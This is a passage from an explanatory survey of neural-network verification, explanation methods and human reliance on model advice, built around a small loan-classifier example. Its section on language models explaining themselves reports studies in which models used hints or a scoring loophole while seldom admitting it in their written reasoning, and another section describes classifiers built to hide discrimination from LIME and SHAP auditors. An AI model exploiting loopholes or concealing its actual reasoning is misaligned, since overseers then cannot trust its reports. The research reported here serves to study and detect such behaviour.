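4. The score lies between 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and 1 − 0 = 1.

This leaves the question open, because the lower bound of −0.2 is negative. But no customer can have that score, since the bound combines the lowest h1, which requires an income of 0.6, with the highest h2, which requires an income of 1.

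Linear bound propagation reduces this error by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Between −0.4 and 0.4, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.2. Putting this line in place of h2 gives

s ≥ (a − b) − 0.5(a + b − 1) − 0.2 = 0.5a − 1.5b + 0.3.

The right side is smallest at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, where it equals 0. This is better than −0.2, but the score must be above 0, so the question is still unanswered.

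The last step splits the problem by whether the second neuron is off or on. When it is off, h2 = 0 and s = a − b, which is at least 0.2. When it is on, s = (a − b) − (a + b − 1) = 1 − 2b, which is also at least 0.2. These two cases cover every customer in the region, so the property holds. On larger networks, verifiers use a method called branch and bound, which repeatedly splits neurons or input ranges and computes new bounds for each part.

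A solver can also begin by looking for a violation. NeuralSAT, one of thirteen verifiers that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare, combines bounds with a search method from logic solvers. Such a search works roughly like this:

1. The solver writes down the network's equations, the region and the negation of the property, here s ≤ 0.
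2. It chooses whether a neuron is on or off, which makes that neuron's equation linear.
3. It checks whether any input could still satisfy all the constraints. If not, it records the choices that caused the conflict, so that it never tries them together again.
4. It continues until it finds a violating input or has ruled out every combination.

In the example, the first neuron is always on, because a − b is at least 0.2. If the second is off, s ≤ 0 requires a − b ≤ 0, which is impossible. If it is on, s ≤ 0 requires debts of at least 0.5, which lie outside the region. This rules out every combination of on and off neurons, so the property holds. A network with 300 neurons could have more than 10⁹⁰ combinations, so the solver depends on good bounds to rule out large groups of them at once.

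If the bank extended the region to debts of 0.7, the solver could return a customer with an income of 0.6 and debts of 0.7. This customer's score is −0.3, so the extended property is false.

### What a proof, a counterexample or a timeout justifies

With a proof, the bank can rely on the property for every input in the region, including untested ones. The bank wouldn't need a monitor to check that the small network lends to customers with high incomes and low debts. It would still need other evidence that lending to them is a good idea.

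A counterexample gives the bank a reason to repair the model, or to send predictions in the affected region to a person until the developer repairs it. The developer can also use the counterexample to train the model. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that uses violations of monotonicity as extra training data.

Often the verifier runs out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. An undecided query is not evidence that the property holds, so the bank should not record it as a pass. The bank can allow more time, ask about a smaller region, or have Alice review the predictions there.

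Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a proof requires trusting the verifier. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the one that claims a counterexample. In the long term, they want verifiers to output proofs that others can check. They also discourage guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided instance, and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

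Rounding complicates even the check of a counterexample, because verifiers often reason about exact numbers but computers round them. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not count the result as refuting another tool's proof.

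### What current verifiers can prove

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

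The total depends heavily on the mix of problems. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single set of very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those instances. Without that set, the share it solved falls to 91%, and this share varies widely between the other sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
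| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Verification has become much faster for the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each and advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified them, checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

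How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGGNet-16 is the largest in the table, but some of its properties allow changes to only one pixel. Vision transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, far more than any other. No tool found a counterexample to these claims, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. For traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

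How the proposers choose instances affects the success rate as much as the network does. For CIFAR-100 they removed images for which a simple bound was enough, so α,β-CROWN's 80% success rate understates how often it would succeed on ordinary images. In a separate test on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, the tool ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It solved 63% of the competition's 60 instances from the same classifiers, a set that deliberately includes many of the slow properties.

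Most of these problems concern small changes to a given input, but monotonicity has to hold over the whole input space, which is why *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) calls it a harder target. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking monotonicity is as hard in theory as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply. Both claims can hold, because worst-case difficulty does not determine how long a given query takes, and wider regions generally give looser bounds.

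The competition's new property format can express conditions that compare several runs of one network, which monotonicity requires. On a new set of 50 monotonicity instances for the aircraft networks, four tools found a counterexample in every instance. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this set, so it is unclear whether its designers chose properties they expected the networks to violate.

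### Sampling and behavioural tests for language models

Large language models can have thousands of times more parameters than VGGNet-16. Their inputs are also hard to enclose in a region. For the text classifiers in VNN-COMP, for example, a language model first turns a sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers. The verifier then checks whether a small network gives the right class to every point in the smallest box around those lists. A proof covers the small network but not the language model in front of it, and a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no actual sentence.

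For a language model as a whole, a developer can instead sample inputs and count violations. Suppose that the bank uses a chatbot that must never promise anyone a loan. The developer draws n customer questions at random from those it expects and finds no violation. If the true violation rate were p or higher, the chance of this result would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

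p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 questions and no violations, the limit is about 0.1%. If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, it could still make up to about 100 improper promises. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million questions without a violation. If 12 of the 3,000 answers contained a promise, the observed rate would be 0.4% and the upper limit about 0.65%.

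This bound holds only if the sampled questions resemble those the chatbot will receive. A customer who tries to trick it into a promise picks questions deliberately. Someone also has to judge each answer correctly, and if a second model judges the answers, its mistakes carry over into the result.

Some tools in VNN-COMP also use sampling. SobolBox samples a network's inputs and searches for extreme outputs near the most promising points. It reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. This is strong evidence but not a proof. On a set of 21 image-generation problems, the organisers penalised two of its answers as incorrect.

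Behavioural test suites use chosen cases instead of random ones. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, which helps developers write such suites for language software. Some of its tests check basic abilities. Others make a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing a person's name. A third kind makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. The last two kinds check the irrelevance and monotonicity queries on a sample of inputs. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

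A failed test is a counterexample, as conclusive as one from a solver. A passed test covers only its own case, and since nobody drew the cases at random, the 3/n bound doesn't apply. For example, the bank might test whether clearing a customer's debts ever turns an approval into a refusal, but write tests only for people with high incomes. The loan classifier would pass them all, because 001 and 000 both get a loan and 011 and 010 are both refused. The failures occur only among people with low incomes.

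### When the proved property is the wrong one

Verification arguably only moves the problem from the model to the property. A classifier that refuses every applicant satisfies the property that clearing debts never turns an approval into a refusal, because it never approves anyone. Robustness has the same weakness, since a stable prediction can be wrong. One image classifier in VNN-COMP 2026, trained to withstand relatively large changes to its input, labels only 57% of unaltered test images correctly.

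Even a sensible property may cover too few inputs. The two-neuron network provably lends to everyone with a high income and low debts. But for a customer with debts of 0.7, raising the income from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the score from −0.1 to −0.3. The proof didn't reveal this because it doesn't cover those customers.

The property being checked may also be a proxy for a different goal. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* treats monotonicity as the way to ensure fairness in credit scoring. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* treats monotonicity and counterfactual fairness (roughly, that a person's prediction would not change if they belonged to a different group) as different specifications, even if they are equally hard to check. The second view is more convincing, because a model could raise scores for higher incomes and lower debts in every case and still subtract ten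 points from everyone of one nationality.

The objection is a good reason to check several properties together and to measure accuracy as well. It is a weaker reason to avoid verification, because a written property is easier to criticize than a vague expectation. The bank's rule about debts, for example, is debatable. A lender could argue that someone who pays a mortgage on time is a safer customer than someone with no credit record, so taking on debt could reasonably help. Given the pair 101 and 100, the bank would then check what its debt feature records, and perhaps separate debts in good standing from debts in arrears, before changing the model.

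## What the answers cost to compute and when they are wrong

The loan classifier has only eight possible customers, so any query about it can be answered almost instantly. A bank's real model may have hundreds of features. At that size, the kind of model largely determines whether a query takes milliseconds or never finishes, and some of the queries that finish return false answers.

### Nine queries and seven kinds of model

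In 2021, Audemard and colleagues studied nine of the queries described above, three for explanation and six for verification, to find out for which kinds of two-class model an algorithm can answer them efficiently. They call a query tractable if an algorithm can answer it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

All nine queries are tractable for decision trees. None is tractable for any of the other six kinds of model they studied, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Those six are:

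- random forests;
- boosted trees, which add up scores from many trees;
- Boolean multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of neurons that output only 0 or 1;
- binarized neural networks, whose weights and signals are mostly −1 or 1;
- decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules;
- formulas that join several "and" conditions with "or".

The loan classifier's formula belongs to the last group, so even a model that is easy to read can belong to a family that is hard to query.

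Decision trees are easy to query because their paths never overlap. The tree version of the loan classifier, which tests income first, has four paths. Each path fixes two features and leaves one free, so it covers two customers. Two paths end in "grant", so the tree grants four loans. To test whether "no debts" forces a refusal, a program follows every path that "no debts" allows. One of them ends in "grant", so having no debts does not force a refusal. Random forests are harder to query because the vote depends on one path from each tree, and fifty trees with ten paths each have up to 10⁵⁰ combinations of paths.

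The hardness proof for sufficient reasons works by rewriting SAT, a well-known hard problem, as a question about a prediction. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes a given logical formula α true. Let α have n − 1 variables.

1. Build a classifier with n features that grants a loan when α is true of the customer and at least one feature is 0.
2. Take the customer whose features are all 1. The classifier refuses this customer, because no feature is 0.
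3. Ask for a sufficient reason for the refusal.

If no values make α true, the classifier refuses everyone, so the only sufficient reason is the empty set. If some values make α true, a customer with those values and a 0 for the extra feature gets a loan, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason for refusal. A fast method for computing a sufficient reason would therefore also solve SAT quickly, by checking whether the reason is empty. Audemard and colleagues complete the proof by efficiently rewriting such classifiers as forests, boosted trees and networks.

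The result concerns the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, says that clever encodings and fast solvers have made it possible to explain fairly complex tree ensembles. For neural networks, however, he sees no observable improvement in computing ordinary sufficient reasons since the first experiments in 2019. Researchers have turned to computing reasons that hold only within some distance of the instance, a task closely related to checking robustness.

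Computing time also depends on how many explanations the user wants. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares a new logic-based tool with PyXAI. The new tool always finished in time on decision trees and was competitive on random forests when computing one explanation, but it struggled to list all of a forest's explanations.

### Compiling the model or settling for longer reasons

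A developer can do most of the computation once by translating the model into a form that is easy to query. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) does this with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two values and output the larger and the smaller. Ji and Darwiche replace "larger" with "or" and "smaller" with "and". The network's inputs are formulas, one per tree, each true when its tree votes to grant. With three trees, the outputs are formulas for "at least one tree votes to grant", "at least two do" and "all three do". The second is the forest's majority vote. They then convert this formula into a graph, from which they can compute the complete reason for any decision in time proportional to the graph's size.

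This translation takes more computation than encoding a forest for a SAT solver, and the solver-based methods can handle forests with more trees. But those methods usually compute one explanation at a time. The compiled version gives Alice every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation, along with the decision's robustness and all the shortest ways to reverse it.

If Alice needs only one reason and can tolerate an unnecessary feature value in it, a cheaper test will do. PyXAI's developers call the result a tree-specific reason. Suppose that a boosted tree computes the loan classifier with two trees and grants a loan when their scores add up to more than 0:

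- the first gives high-income customers +1 if they have never repaid a loan and −1 if they have, and gives everyone else 0;
- the second gives low-income customers +1 if they have debts and −1 if they do not, and gives everyone else 0.

Customer 101 gets a loan, and the low income can be dropped from the reason. The remaining values, "no repaid loan and debts", fit only customers 001 and 101, who both get loans. But the fast test keeps the income, because it looks for the lowest score in each tree separately, finds 0 in both, and so cannot rule out a refusal. No customer can get both zeros, since one requires a low income and the other a high income. Bound propagation loses precision in the same way.

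Here the algorithm can still drop the repayment history and end with "low income and debts", which is minimal. On larger models, the explanation may include values that aren't needed to force the prediction. It would still be true of the model, but Alice might object to the unnecessary values.

The direct reason read from a single decision tree can also include redundant features. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) cites earlier proofs that a path can contain arbitrarily many of them.

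### Distilling a boosted tree into a decision tree

Distillation means building a simpler model that imitates a more complex one. In *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2026) start with an accurate boosted tree and a less accurate decision tree. Whenever the two predictions for a case differ, they compute a tree-specific reason for the boosted tree's prediction, turn it into a rule and rectify the decision tree so that its predictions match the rule. One rule can resolve several differences. On compas, a dataset about reoffending, a median of 71 corrections resolved 254 differences.

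They then tried to compute sufficient reasons for 100 random instances from each of 13 datasets, with a limit of 180 seconds per instance. The table shows six of the datasets. The mean times exclude instances that timed out.

| Dataset | Distillation, once | Reason from boosted tree | Timeouts, boosted tree | Reason from decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 39.7 s | 102 s | 54 of 100 | 0.62 s |
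| biodegradation | 22.8 s | 88 s | 20 of 100 | 0.55 s |
| contraceptive | 4.8 s | 72 s | 85 of 100 | 0.02 s |
| breast-tumor | 0.8 s | 78 s | 19 of 100 | 0.004 s |
| compas | 5.0 s | 23 s | 0 of 100 | 0.007 s |
| cnae | 0.02 s | 0.05 s | 0 of 100 | 0.0003 s |

Computations on the decision trees never timed out. In every dataset, the time saved on the first explanation made up, on average, for the time spent on distillation. Some of the trees grew enormously, with the one for biodegradation going from 183 nodes to 76,331. A tree that size is too large for a person to read, but a program can still query it in about half a second.

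The comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the decision tree is a different model from the boosted tree. The researchers corrected each decision tree until it agreed with the boosted tree on every test case, using those same cases to find the disagreements. The perfect match is therefore no evidence that the two would agree on new customers, and a reason can be true of the decision tree but false of the boosted tree. A bank could avoid this by using the decision tree in place of the boosted tree, or by checking each reason against the boosted tree before using it.

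A fully equivalent tree would remove the problem, but in the worst case it is exponentially large. The researchers also tested an existing tool that turns a random forest into a single equivalent tree. With a four-hour limit and forests of only ten shallow trees, the tool finished on two of the 13 datasets, and one of the resulting trees had 7.8 million nodes.

### A query language for explanations

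Each type of explanation so far has needed its own algorithm. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, propose a language in which users write down what they want to know, much as they would query a database. Its queries are about partial instances, such as (1, ?, 0) for a customer with a low income, no debts and an unknown repayment history. The language has four basic tests:

- whether one partial instance only adds values to another;
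- whether one partial instance has at most as many known values as another;
- whether the model grants a loan to everyone who fits a partial instance;
- whether the model refuses everyone who fits it.

"Low income and no debts" is a sufficient reason for Bob's refusal because the model refuses everyone who fits (1, ?, 0), but not everyone who fits (1, ?, ?) or (?, ?, 0).

An earlier language called FOIL could not express a query for the sufficient reason with the fewest features. Some FOIL queries were so hard that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of SAT-solver calls could answer them, even for a decision tree. ExplAIner limits how users can combine the tests, so that the number of SAT-solver calls needed for a given query does not depend on the model's size. A part of the language called Opt-FOIL computes a best explanation, such as the shortest, with a number of calls that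 grows only polynomially.

These guarantees require the last two tests to be fast. The tests are fast for decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit but not for random forests, which a bank would have to compile first. A single call can also take a long time, so a fixed number of calls doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

### Feature scores that disagree or hide bias

LIME and SHAP can avoid an exhaustive search by sampling, but they do not guarantee that the features with the highest scores force the prediction. In Bob's case, LIME gives the largest score to his lack of debts. If Alice took that as the reason for the refusal, customer 000, who has no debts and gets a loan, would be a counterexample. Alexey Ignatiev reported in 2020 that heuristic explanations can have many such counterexamples.

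Different methods also give different scores for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that their results often differed. The practitioners they studied tended to choose between conflicting results by rules of thumb. Even SHAP alone ranks Bob's debts first or last depending on the comparison population. Two methods that agree could both be wrong, so agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

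A dishonest developer can exploit the sampling. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminate on real cases but look harmless to LIME and SHAP. Both tools query the model on altered copies of an instance, and many of these copies look unlike real data. The attack uses a detector that tells real inputs from altered ones. For a bank, it could work like this:

- if an application looks real, refuse or grant the loan by nationality;
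- if it looks like an altered copy, decide by income.

The tools then show that income matters and nationality does not, even though the model discriminates against real applicants. An auditor would do better to take real applications, change only the nationality and compare the decisions. With access to the whole model, the auditor could also use a verification query to test whether nationality is irrelevant. The detector would not hide the discrimination from this test, because the query covers real-looking applications too.

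### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that exact attribution scores can also fail to answer common questions, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for a comparison population. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

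The theorem makes two assumptions:

- the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and part of the comparison population lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about;
- the class of possible models is rich enough to include any model that behaves in a given way inside the neighbourhood and continues in straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

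Suppose that a user wants to tell a rising model from a falling one and sees only the attributions. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case over all such models. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the attributions and guesses at random does equally well.

The two-neuron network from the previous section, for example, scores an applicant with an income of 0.4 and debts of 0.7 at −0.1. If SHAP compares this applicant with people who have the same debts but incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1, whose average score is −0.2, it attributes 0 to debts and +0.1 to income. A second model ignores debts. Its score equals income up to 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0.2 at an income of 1. It scores the applicant at 0.4 and the comparison group at 0.3 on average, so income again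 gets +0.1. A small rise in income would lower the applicant's score in the first model and raise it in the second, so the applicant can't tell from the +0.1 which to expect.

The theorem is about the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that real training may seldom produce such awkward models. Most attribution methods also identify linear models correctly. But the paper reports errors in typical cases too. For models of the form axⁿ − x with a random value of a, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time, given a suitable comparison population. On neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the feature matters at all. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was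 close to guessing.

These experiments make the defence hard to sustain for neural networks, at least for questions about what happens when a feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend running the model many times on changed inputs, which answers such questions directly.

Another response is to change the payout that Shapley values divide. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the use of Shapley values in explanation as provably lacking in rigour. Marques-Silva blames the payout rather than the Shapley value itself, and describes a logic-based alternative. In a simple version, the payout is 1 for a set of features that forces the prediction and 0 for any other set. Bob's features can be revealed in six orders. Debts complete a forcing set in four of them, and income and the repaid loan in one each, so the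 scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Income no longer scores 0, so Alice can see that it belongs to some sufficient reason, but she still can't tell which one from the scores.

### Bugs in logical explainers and network verifiers

A correct sufficient reason may guarantee less than a user assumes. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that it guarantees only the predicted class, not the score. If a bank grants loans when a boosted tree's score is above 0, two customers who share a sufficient reason could score 0.1 and 3. A bank that sends borderline cases to Alice would want to send her only the first customer.

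The software can also be wrong. *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2025) tested PyXAI's explanations against the formal definitions and reported errors on most of the datasets examined. Some sufficient reasons did not guarantee the prediction, many more were not minimal, and there were also faulty contrastive explanations.

PyXAI's developers responded on the library's website in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They admit one bug, which they say they have fixed. PyXAI mishandled ties, where the trees of a random forest split evenly between two classes, so it sometimes returned explanations that were false of the model. The developers attribute the other errors to different definitions and to the omission of facts about how conditions are connected, such as that everyone over 30 is also over 5.

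Their example is a model that approves a medicine for patients older than 5 who are either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. It approves the medicine for an unvaccinated patient aged 25. The critics define a reason as a smallest set of features that is enough for the decision, so the only reason is "aged 25". PyXAI uses the conditions inside the trees and finds two reasons, "older than 5 and no older than 30" and "older than 5 and unvaccinated". The critics count the second as an error because age alone would be enough. The developers reply that the second reason is neither more nor less general than "aged 25", because each covers some patients whom the other does not. They add that reasons built from the trees' conditions can be more useful for finding mistakes. A doctor who knows that children should not take the medicine would see the problem in "older than 5" but not in "aged 25".

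The developers' definition also gives better contrastive explanations in this example. Under the critics' definition, "change the age" is correct because some other age would reverse the approval, even though changing it to 26 would not. PyXAI would output that, to reverse the approval, the patient must be 5 or younger, or both over 30 and vaccinated.

This is a convincing reply to the complaints about minimality, but the tie bug was a failure under either definition. The developers themselves also say that the disputed contrastive explanations are correct only when PyXAI takes the connections between conditions into account. A user therefore has to know which definition the tool uses and make sure those connections are included. Marques-Silva, one of the critics, argues that formal guarantees matter only if someone validates the software that is supposed to provide them.

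Network verifiers can also give false proofs, often because of rounding. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the large numbers are cancelled first. A verifier that adds a neuron's inputs in a different order from the deployed network may therefore prove something about a slightly different network. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found adversarial inputs for networks that a verifier had certified as robust. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with behaviour that rounding errors hid from a verifier.

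### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may treat that text as an explanation. However, the way a model generates text does not ensure that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test this by changing part of the question and, if the answer changes, checking whether the written reasoning mentions the part that was changed.

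In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favours a certain answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that gave wrong answers a high score. In most of these tasks, the model learned to use the loophole over 99% of the time but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

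Another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, and gave plausible but inconsistent arguments. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude's results differ so much between the two studies because the studies measure different failures, so neither figure is a general rate of unfaithfulness.

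The hint test also uses easy hints, which a model can follow without writing anything down. In August 2025, the research organisation METR repeated the test with clues that models had to work through in writing, and the models almost always revealed in their reasoning that they had used the clues. A long calculation that a model could not do without writing it down is therefore better evidence of how it reached an answer than a sentence of justification. These results are for 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones.

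### Checks before acting on an answer

Running the model again reveals many of these errors. Alice or the developer can run the appropriate check for each answer before acting on it.

- For any explanation, confirm that the explainer and the deployed model give the same prediction for the instance. A mismatch suggests that the explainer describes a different model, for example one that breaks ties in another way.
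- For a sufficient reason, keep the stated values, draw the others at random and run the model. One different prediction refutes the reason. If 3,000 draws all agree, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.1% of customers drawn in this way are exceptions.
- To see whether a sufficient reason contains an unnecessary value, release that value as well and draw again. If the prediction never changes, the value may be unnecessary.
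- For a contrastive explanation, make the exact change that the user has in mind and run the model.
- For a feature score, change the feature by a realistic amount, then recompute the score with another comparison population.
- For a proof, run a second verifier and test the deployed software on inputs near the edge of the region.
- For a language model's stated reason, edit the fact that it cites and ask again. If the answer stays the same, that fact alone probably did not decide it.

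How thoroughly to check an explanation depends on how it will be used. Alice loses some time and may get one case wrong if a false explanation leads her to reject a prediction. But if the developer turns the same explanation into a rule for correcting the model, the rule can change the decision for every customer it covers. Random sampling could miss a rare exception, so the developer should have a solver check the explanation before writing the rule.

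## Whether explanations help people accept right predictions and refuse wrong ones

Even an explanation that accurately describes the model can lead Alice to the wrong decision about Bob, because she still has to judge whether the refusal is right. Many controlled experiments have studied how people make this judgement. Typically, researchers give participants a series of cases with a model's advice, show explanations to only some participants, and compare the groups' decisions.

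Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is overriding a right one. Alice over-relies on the model if she signs Bob's refusal letter although he would have repaid the loan. She under-relies on it if she uses her second rule to refuse customer 101, who would also have repaid.

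### Counting changes of mind

Researchers often measure reliance by how often people's final answers match right advice and differ from wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out a problem with this. If Alice already wanted to grant a loan and the model agrees, her final "grant" does not show that she relied on the model. They therefore ask participants to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. Two ratios summarise the cases in which the advice contradicts the first answer:

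- relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the final answer is right;
- relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the final answer is right.

Suppose that Alice judges 100 past applications whose outcomes the bank knows, first without explanations and then, on a comparable set, with them.

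| First answer and advice | Cases | Right at the end, no explanations | Right at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Alice wrong, model right | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Alice right, model wrong | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **79** | **79** |

Without explanations, her RAIR is 15/20 = 75% and her RSR is 4/10 = 40%. With explanations, her RAIR rises to 90% and her RSR falls to 10%. She corrects more of her own mistakes but gives up nearly all of her right answers that differ from the model's. Neither change shows in her accuracy, which stays at 79%. The simpler measure, her agreement with right advice, understates the improvement in correcting mistakes because it rises only from 94% to 98%. She would reach 90% accuracy if she could always tell whether she or the model was right.

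Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. Two loan applicants can have identical files and get the same advice, and then one repays and the other defaults. An outcome-based measure counts following the advice as right for one and wrong for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when people follow the model wherever they should expect it to outperform them. This is a fair objection to grading a single decision. It matters less for comparing two groups who judge the same cases, since both face the same unpredictable outcomes, but it means that nobody should expect both ratios to reach 100% in lending.

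### Stated trust and overall accuracy

Asking people whether they trust a model is easier than counting their changes of mind, but it measures an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues note that a person may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation).

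Overall accuracy is most misleading when the model is much more accurate than the people it advises, because anything that persuades them to follow it more often then raises their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

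### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants.

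Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For logic questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences, written by a person even when the answer it supported was wrong.

People who saw only the model's recommendation and confidence were more accurate than either unassisted people or the model alone. On beer reviews they reached 89%, against 82% for unassisted people and 84% for the model. Adding an explanation of the recommendation gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and the other tasks showed no significant benefit either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommendation raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the effects largely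 cancelled out.

For book reviews, however, explaining the recommendation improved participants' accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and everyone learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the model make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation that gave reasons for both answers when the model's confidence was low. It made people less likely to agree with the model in those cases but did not significantly improve their accuracy, perhaps because people who doubt the model may still not know the right answer. Participants' opinions would again overstate the tool's benefit, since on beer reviews 70% called the AI's help useful when a person had written the adaptive explanations, compared with 57% of those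 who saw only the recommendation and confidence.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured both ratios and found a similar trade-off for explanations that show example cases. With examples, RAIR was 0.3–32.9% higher than with explanations based only on features, but RSR was 1.0–24.6% lower than with no explanation. The direction of both effects is fairly clear, but the intervals are too wide to establish their size.

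### Making people think before they accept

People may follow bad advice because they never examine the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people engage with explanations. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace 75% of the time.

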